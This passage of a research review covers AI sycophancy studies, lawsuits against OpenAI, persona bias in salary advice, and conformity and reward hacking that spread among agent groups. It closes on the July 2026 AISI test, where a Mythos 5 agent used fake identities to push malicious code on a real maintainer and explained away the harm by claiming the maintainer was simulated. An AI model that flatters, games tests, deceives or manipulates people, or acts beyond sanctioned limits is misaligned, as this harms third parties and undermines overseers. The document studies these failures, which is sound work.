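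*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. The researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, so that uncritical support could do real harm.

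By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The gap between their willingness to ask friends and family for advice and their willingness to ask the chatbot was also 0.37 points smaller. Each effect was about 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. The participants did not spend less time with other people, and their intellectual humility was not significantly affected. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the changes would grow or fade.

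In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Good evidence also exists on the other side. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision, including investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either discussed the decision with a chatbot or decided alone.

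The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it brought users who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. A more sycophantic version brought users together less, but still left them no further apart than when people decided alone.

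The two sets of findings are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic adviser with no adviser, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic adviser with a critical one. Flattering advice can be better than none and still worse than honest advice. The topics also differ. A chatbot can flatter an investor and still give them useful facts, but in a quarrel it has only the user's side of the story, so there is less information to offset the flattery.

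Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn how much flattery to expect and discount it. If so, a sudden increase is more dangerous than a steady level, because users have not yet adjusted their trust in the chatbot. The April update brought such an increase without an announcement. Infrequent users may also be more exposed, since people who used AI less than weekly showed less convergence in the experiment.

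It is less clear whether competition pushes companies towards more flattery. Cheng and colleagues think it does, because people in their experiments were about 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic model. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between their ordinary and sycophantic versions. People seem to like roughly the amount of flattery that chatbots already provide, which gives companies little reason to increase or reduce it.

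### How newer models score

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported much less sycophancy in the company's next main model. In an offline evaluation with prompts that resembled real use, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI used A/B testing better here than in April, because it measured sycophancy itself as well as whether people liked the model.

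Progress in reducing sycophancy has been uneven across the industry. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of three generations of Google's Gemini models, found that average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in the third generation. The paper describes the increase as statistically reliable but small. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend over time.

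*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding recent test, uses whole conversations. One AI model played a user who pushed for a preferred answer over five messages, and another judged the assistant's replies. A reply failed if, for example, the assistant dropped a sound position because the user insisted. A separate pass-or-fail grade covered whether the reply acknowledged the user's feelings, so the assistant could not score well just by being cold.

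Eight current models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios under ordinary instructions. About a third of the failures were severe. The researchers deliberately made the scenarios difficult, so these rates do not show how often the models flatter people in everyday use. Most of the failures (94%) came after the assistant's first reply, so a test that sends one message and scores one answer would miss them.

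Pulipaka and colleagues then changed the models' instructions.

| Model and instructions | Sycophantic failures | Failures to acknowledge feelings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy with warmth | 8.2% | Under 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
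| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | Under 2% |

Telling a model to put accuracy first removed most of the sycophancy, so OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt plausibly removed much of it before the rollback. But the models then often ignored or dismissed the feelings users had described. Telling them to be both accurate and warm mostly avoided this problem. The researchers had tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules, so they may work less well elsewhere.

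A company that tries to fix sycophancy but measures nothing else may release a model that is harsh with people who are upset. If it responds to the complaints by giving user approval more weight, the model could become sycophantic again, like ChatGPT after the April 2025 update.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI's main promise was that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, reliability and tendency to deceive, could now block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and improve its offline and A/B tests. In some cases, it would let users opt in to an "alpha" phase to try a model and give feedback before launch. It would also announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

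The evidence is strongest for the new evaluations. The *GPT-5 System Card*, published about three months after the rollback, included sycophancy results. In an October 2025 addendum, OpenAI reported working with more than 170 mental health experts and introduced more evaluations, including one for emotional reliance. It reported that after changes to the model, 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of its standards for people in distress. These are the company's own measurements, and a model can improve on a developer's tests without improving as much in other conversations.

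Published scores cannot show whether OpenAI has kept its central promise. The company had a warning of sorts in April 2025 and launched anyway. Evidence would be a case in which an update did well with users but OpenAI held it back because testers disliked its behaviour. Companies rarely announce products they decided not to release, so outsiders may never hear of such a case. OpenAI could make the promise easier to check by publishing the score at which it would stop a launch.

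An alpha phase would give OpenAI more feedback, but it has the same weakness as the A/B test if that feedback is mostly approval. People who volunteer to try new versions of ChatGPT are also likely to be enthusiasts. They could help spot a strange change in tone, as OpenAI's own testers did, but would be less useful for finding harm among people who are lonely or unwell.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

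Dozens of private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI. A San Francisco court is handling many of the cases together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which concern the design and release of GPT-4o. The claims include defective design, negligence and deception. In June 2026 another mother sued the company, alleging that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide, CBS News reported in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

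Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations over several months and convinced him that life was suffering. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that ChatGPT manipulated them for months, causing psychosis. The group expects these cases to join the San Francisco proceeding.

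On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts, alleging that ChatGPT harms teens. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, and the states share lawyers. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, and British Columbia in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

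The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers by claiming that ChatGPT was safe. They allege that it gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Part of their argument concerns sycophancy, as they say the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that the states want courts to order changes to the product and impose financial penalties. Some also want to restrict work on self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI shares human values.

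OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading" protections for different age groups, including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. The company also said it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. The average gives little information about the heaviest users, and most of these cases concern them.

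The states' and families' claims are allegations, and no court has yet tested those filed in October. OpenAI has admitted that the April 2025 update was sycophantic, that this could endanger people's mental health, and that it launched the update despite testers' doubts. But it described the behaviour as unintended, while the states allege that OpenAI designed it deliberately. The states have some support from the employees, who said that daily return visits helped the HH version win. Choosing a version because people use it more is still different from knowing that it will harm them, so what the tone team told management could matter a great deal.

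The experiments on sycophancy cannot show whether ChatGPT caused a particular death or illness. They found modest average changes in adults' attitudes, and none studied suicide or psychosis. The April update also cannot explain most of what the plaintiffs describe, because it was in full use for only about four days. Claims about months of conversations must mainly concern other versions of ChatGPT, including versions that OpenAI never rolled back.

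## Experiments on bias that standard tests miss

A test can miss bias towards groups of people if it asks the wrong kind of question. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models with exam questions and with requests for salary advice. The models showed almost no bias on the exam questions but a lot in their salary advice.

### Exam questions and salary advice

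The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B. For the exam, they used 1,800 multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. They gave each model personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or type of migrant, using instructions such as "You are a migrant", and compared its accuracy across them. In each of eight high-school subjects, Qwen's accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between the male and female personas.

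In the salary advice experiment, a user applying for a job in Denver asked what annual salary to request. The researchers varied the user's persona, the field of work and the seniority of the job, and ran each combination 30 times. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries to women than to men. They also tended to suggest lower salaries to refugees and higher ones to expatriates.

| Test | Comparisons between personas | Statistically significant differences |
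|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 720 | 5 (0.7%) |
| Salary advice, one trait at a time | 400 | 111 (27.8%) |
| Salary advice, "male Asian expatriate" against "female Hispanic refugee" | 40 | 35 (87.5%) |

Only two of the five exam differences remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers built the combined personas from the traits with the highest and lowest average suggestions, so the last row is an extreme case. These counts also measure how consistent the gaps were, and a consistent gap can still be small in dollars.

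A multiple-choice exam question has the same right answer whoever asks it, and a slight bias shows up only if it is strong enough to change the letter the model chooses. When a user asks what salary to request, there is no single right answer and the suggested figure can shift by any amount, so even a slight bias can show up.

However, the two tests also differed in that the persona described the model in the exam but the user in the salary test. An intermediate experiment helps to separate the effects of these differences. A user of a stated sex answered the same kind of exam question and asked the model whether the answer was correct. There were several significant differences, and in all of them models accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. Exam questions can therefore reveal some bias if the persona describes the user.

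The user asked what salary to request, and an applicant's sex is no reason to request less for the same job. The lower figures might seem realistic because women do earn less on average, but advice that follows the existing pay gap could help to preserve it.

### Where a lean can enter

The most obvious source of bias is the training text, which contains both stereotypes and accurate reports of unequal pay. Sorokovikova and colleagues cite an earlier argument that no automatic procedure can remove every harmful association a model learns from this text, because such associations look like any other regularity in language until someone sees their consequences.

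User feedback is unlikely to correct the problem. Suppose an agent advises a woman to ask for $90,000 but would have advised a man to ask for $100,000. She sees only her own figure, finds the answer helpful and clicks thumbs-up. Feedback may even introduce new bias. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that flawed training made the models too agreeable towards groups that stereotypes usually target, which would explain why the models accepted more wrong answers from women.

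Bias can also come from the agent's standing instructions or its memory. A product that remembers earlier conversations may have stored a user's sex or country of origin, which could affect its answers about pay even if the user doesn't mention it again. Sorokovikova and colleagues argue that memory makes this kind of bias hard to avoid. They did not test a model with memory, but they cite research in which a candidate's first name alone produced disparities in job-related answers. A developer who evaluates an agent with an empty memory could easily miss this bias.

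### The naming game

Bias can also form between agents that show none on their own. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, demonstrated this with a "naming game", which researchers had already used to study how people settle on shared words. The study appeared in Science Advances in 2025. Most of its groups had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and the game worked as follows:

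1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees the rules, a list of letters in random order, and a record of its last five interactions. The record contains both players' choices and the points earned.
3. Both agents choose a letter at the same time. They each gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ.
4. The program adds the result to both agents' memories and picks another pair.

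The agents received no reward for agreement across the group, and their instructions did not mention a group. Even so, every group came to use a single letter. With ten letters to choose from, groups using three of the four models did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Since the letters were interchangeable, each should have won equally often. Some won much more often than others, and individual agents' preferences did not always explain why. In a version with only the letters Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. By its third interaction, the chance of choosing M had risen to 56.3%.

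The bias toward M came from how the model reacted to mixed experiences. When an agent played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, it chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the roles of M and Q were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. An unbiased agent would return to its first option equally often in both cases. Testing a single fresh agent cannot reveal this difference, because the agent has no history to react to. Once M has a small advantage, agents meet it more often, succeed with it more often and keep using it.

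The researchers also tested how easily a few agents could overturn an established letter. They took a group that had agreed on one letter and added a "committed minority" that always played the other. The share of the group needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest figure came from Llama 3 in groups of 48, where 2% is about one agent. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Some groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed minority.

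### How a small lean grows

A simplified calculation shows how quickly copying can enlarge a lean. Suppose every agent looks at its last five partners and copies the majority. If a share p of a very large group prefers option A, the probability that at least three of five random partners prefer A is

p′ = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The terms cover the cases where exactly three, four and five partners prefer A. Starting from 52%, the share who prefer A rises to about 54%, 57% and 63% over three rounds, and reaches 98% after three more. Near an even split, each round almost doubles the share's distance from 50%.

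This example starts with a bias, whereas the naming game can create one. It also leaves out chance, which matters in small groups. If 24 agents each have a 52% chance of choosing A, the share choosing A typically varies by about 10 percentage points, so B will often get ahead by chance and win. With 10,000 agents, the share varies by only about half a point, and A almost always wins. So a bias that looks weak and erratic in a small trial can make the outcome nearly certain in a large system.

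The same three researchers and a colleague found this pattern in a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), which used two-word versions of the game. The word pairs were connected with race, nationality, sex and sexuality. Individual GPT-4o agents had almost no preference between "White" and "African", but as the groups grew, the share that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%.

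Interaction could also reverse a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups settled on "her" with two of the models and "his" with the other two, although single agents behaved almost identically across all four. A developer could not have predicted these outcomes from tests of one agent or from the results of another company's model. The words had no meaning within the game and nobody gained or lost from the choice, so the outcomes are not evidence of discrimination.

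### Following the majority on real opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used opinions instead of arbitrary labels. They tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 100 pairs of positions such as "pro-immigration" and "anti-immigration". One agent at a time saw what all the others supported and then chose a side. The probability of choosing the first position closely followed

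P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the group's current balance, from −1 (everyone supports the second position) to +1 (everyone supports the first). h is the agent's own lean, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1.

As a made-up example, suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, the agent chooses the first position 60% of the time. When 90% of the others support the second position, it chooses the first only 6% of the time. Nearly every agent would then join the majority, and the group could stay with the second position even though its members favor the first when evenly split. According to the researchers' theory, this can happen at β = 2 whenever h is between about -0.27 and 0.27.

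About 60% of the opinion pairs fell in this range for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In one test with Google's Gemma 3, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group adopted that opinion and kept it after the researchers removed the added agents. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect, because the model already leaned too strongly toward one opinion.

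In this experiment, "misaligned" means only that a group has gone against its members' usual preference. Some of the pairs were as harmless as tea and coffee. The agents saw only a list of who supported what, without arguments or facts, and had to reply with just an opinion. An agent with evidence to consider would probably follow the crowd less.

### Did the agents already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) offered a different explanation for the naming game results. Research on such games is probably in the models' training data, so the agents may have reproduced findings they had learned. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's instructions to 14 models. Most recognised it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would converge.

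The original team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). When they asked models about the set-up, every answer described a game between two players rather than a population. They also pointed out that an agent following a memorised script should stick with the established letter, yet committed minorities changed it.

Barrie and Törnberg's explanation could account for much of the agreement, but it does not explain why groups prefer M to Q, or why different models favour different letters. The origin of the behaviour also matters less for safety than for social science. Agents in commercial products learn from much the same text, and a habit of copying could cause problems in those products whether or not it came from published research.

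### Cheating that spreads through a team

If agents copy each other's letters and opinions, they might copy misconduct too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and required agents to report any problem they could not solve as specified. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each entry marked as accepted or rejected.

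| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Team record showing only honest work | 4% |
| Team record showing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record showing a cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed | 34% |

The rate in the first round was high because team members were told, in one sentence, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Without it, team members with an empty record cheated in only 4 of 68.

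Cheats still did harm after they were rejected. The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Cheating could also carry over to other work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

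Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

These results support the idea that behavior can spread between agents without retraining. The cause is only partly the same as in the naming game, because a cheat in the record gives an agent a working method as well as an example to follow, and no honest solution could pass the faulty test. The label also matters, since adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

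The headline number of agents overstates the breadth of the evidence, because 16,129 of them were GPT-5.6 Luna and the total counts an agent again in every round it played. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Anthropic's models are still not immune. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found that cheating spread between coding agents, including from small open models to stronger commercial ones. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study. A model's rank seems to depend on its version and the set-up, so a good result in one team is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

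Warnings help most when they come early. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate warned them about an unlabelled cheat. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that agents pass on to each other, from a love of whales to the belief that AI should dominate people. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions protected it almost completely. Harmful ideas spread less easily than harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the idea of AI supremacy while Gemini 3 Flash did not. Developers can easily add such a warning, but they have to anticipate the kind of influence their agents will face.

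### A preference for AI-written text

Agents that read and rank text may also put people at a disadvantage. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), language models chose between texts about products and papers, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly favoured the AI-written version. The researchers also recorded how often people preferred it, since a shared preference might only mean that the AI text was better.

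If hiring or purchasing agents share this preference, applicants and sellers who write for themselves could lose out to those who use a chatbot. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the same results, suggests that choosing a judge from a different developer would not help much. It found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing, and the models appear to favor AI text in general. A better test would give the agent human-written and AI-written versions of a text with the same facts and check whether its choice changes.

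### From experiments to products

The salary study and the naming game used models that newer ones have replaced, so their exact figures are a poor guide to current products. The salary gaps might be smaller now, or the bias might have moved to questions that developers test less often. The evidence on copying is more recent. Vaid's agents ran mainly on 2026 models, and De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models tended to follow the majority more closely.

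It is less clear how well the results transfer to ordinary work. The naming game and the opinion experiments used identical agents with very little information. A real group may mix models from several companies, as public agent networks such as Moltbook do, and its agents can use tools and consult documents and people. In a mixed group, the models' different biases could cancel out, or the group could adopt the bias of the model least likely to change its answer.

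Some cases outside controlled experiments look similar. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs at Google DeepMind. One agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproven conjecture trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Nobody had planted this cheat, and the automatic acceptance resembles the label in Vaid's experiments. Vaid adds that some agents reported the cheating but had no tools to stop it.

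Such cases rarely show how much the agents influenced each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board, but notes that agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided what each agent saw.

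### Testing agents in groups

The evidence justifies group tests for agents that will work in groups, even though nobody yet knows how often these problems occur in products. Anthropic has begun studying groups of agents, and acknowledged in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that it is still very uncertain how they will interact at scale.

A useful test would run the same agents alone and together, with the instructions, memory and tools they will have in deployment. It would cover several group sizes, since Flint and colleagues found that some biases appear or reverse as a group grows. Some runs should begin with a planted example of bad behavior, because a group that behaves well without one may still copy the first cheating it sees.

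Such tests need many runs because each run produces only one outcome for the whole group. If 24 of 40 groups settle on the same option, the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 75%. Narrowing that range to five points either side of the estimate would take about 370 runs.

Flint and colleagues found a method for their game that needs fewer model calls. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers recorded the model's choice probabilities for each history and then simulated large groups without calling the model again. An agent that reads emails and remembers its customers has far too many possible histories for this method, so its developer would have to run the real agents and accept less precise results.

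## The UK test of July 2026: an agent that used fake identities on a real person

In July 2026, an AI agent invented several people and used them to press a software developer to accept harmful code. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 and was taking a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The developer had nothing to do with the test. AISI had given the agent access to the open internet, whereas the agents in the experiments on bias and copied cheating could affect only each other.

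### What AISI was testing

AISI wanted to measure how well current models can attack computer systems, since criminals might use them for this. It set a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a small practice network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the test was deliberately permissive. The agents had internet access because a human attacker would have it, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which normally block dangerous actions. The public cannot use these models under such conditions. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

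AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent failures. The share of runs with such actions is a better measure, and for Mythos 5 it was about one in five.

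Some of the instructions were also faulty. They prohibited access to the part of the network that the agent needed for the intended solution, which left almost no honest way to succeed. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway in 7 of its 10 runs with the faulty instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions.

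### How the agent pressed the maintainer

In the most serious run, the agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the practice network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so it searched the site for a project the machine might be downloading. It chose an open-source project. Anyone can read the code of such a project and propose changes, but a maintainer decides which changes to accept, so the agent had to persuade a person.

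The agent researched the project's maintainers, proposed a change containing harmful code, and emailed them while posing as a human user. An outside developer who had safely examined other code from the agent warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent then created a second identity, which vouched for the change by email and endorsed it in the public discussion. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent also replied, "I don't think your warning is fair". When a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an honest mistake, appeared to fix them, and tried to add the harmful code again.

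The maintainer refused. The agent was still pressing when it reached the limit on how much text it could process and the run ended.

The agent's conduct fits Park and colleagues' definition of deception more clearly than anything CICERO did. CICERO's promises mostly matched its plan when it sent them, whereas this agent's identities, endorsement and excuse were false from the start and all served the same goal. The agent was also manipulative, because a second user's approval looks like independent support and a complaint about unfairness puts pressure on someone who has good reason to be suspicious. It had no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not seen a model do this to real people before.

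One agent also left public messages on GitHub in which it offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. Here the bad examples came from another agent, whereas Vaid's experiments used planted ones.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI was not monitoring the agents' conduct as the test ran, so the maintainer and the outside developer had protected the project without AISI's help. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this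 depended on human vigilance. Maintainers are often volunteers, and an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked another maintainer in an incident described later.

### Replaying the incident

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October 2026. A transcript cannot show what would have made an agent stop, so both organisations replayed the run many times without internet access. They changed what the model knew and used another AI system to supply realistic responses to its actions.

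*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's method. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress, then continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its harmful change and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. From each version, they either let the model continue its task or asked it direct questions.

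Anthropic replayed the run from early, middle and late points. Its results below come from Bot Mutiny's account.

| Where the replay began | What the investigators changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the harmful change (AISI) | Added 16 clarifications | Continued the attack in all 25 runs |
| Just before the harmful change (AISI) | Added 16 clarifications and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |
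| Early (Anthropic) | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of runs |
| Early (Anthropic) | Edited its earlier reasoning to note possible harm to real people | Began in 13% |
| Middle or late (Anthropic) | Nothing | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Middle or late (Anthropic) | Edited the record to show that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

Once the attack was under way, telling Mythos 5 that its target was real made almost no difference. An outright ban had far more effect, but Mythos 5 still ignored it in 3 of 25 runs, which is unsafe. AISI counted preparations as well as completed harmful acts as continued attacks.

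Anthropic suggests that an attack gains "momentum". Its results fit this but do not establish it, because the early and late edits differed in content as well as timing. The early edit added a mention of harm to the model's own reasoning, whereas the late edit supplied a fact and left the model to draw the conclusion. Making the same edit at both points would separate the effect of timing from that of content. Either way, developers would do well to state limits before a task starts. Early warnings worked best in Vaid's experiments too.

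### What Mythos 5 did and how it answered

When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered, after about four clarifications, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it attacked when they let it continue from the same summary.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed this inconsistency, often continuing the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack at all. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear inconsistency in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

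Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Much of that training may resemble a short conversation in which the ethical question is plain. On a long task, the model has to raise the question unprompted, and it often doesn't. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included any written reasoning about harm to real people. A direct question may therefore prompt the model to consider harm that it overlooks during the task.

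An evaluator can only learn how an agent treats people by giving it a task in which treating them badly would help it succeed. Mythos 5 would have done well on a test that only asked about its values, but that test would have measured the wrong thing, as did the checks before the ChatGPT update of April 2025.

### Poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested or that its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 was partly right in July, since it was taking a test on a practice network, but it wrongly treated a stranger on the internet as part of the exercise.

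Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real. They judged 15 kinds of argument the models used to be clearly invalid, and some of these were very common. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model they compared.

| Reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| The project had an instruction file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human programmers use these assistants |
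| The maintainer's profile mentioned AI tools | 83% | Real programmers often mention them |
| The maintainer invited contributions | 49% | This is normal for open-source projects |
| The exercise had to be solvable | 34% | This assumes that attacking the project was the intended solution |
| The date was 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the need to finish the task influences the conclusion. All the invalid arguments they found supported the belief that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability does not explain them. As Mythos 5 got further into the task, it also answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence had not changed.

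The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it first appears. The researchers knew that the maintainer was real and compiled their list from answers they had seen, so they may have been less likely to notice bad arguments for the correct conclusion. They could check this by asking the same questions about an invented maintainer. If the models then made equally poor arguments that the person was real, they would simply be bad at telling real people from invented ones.

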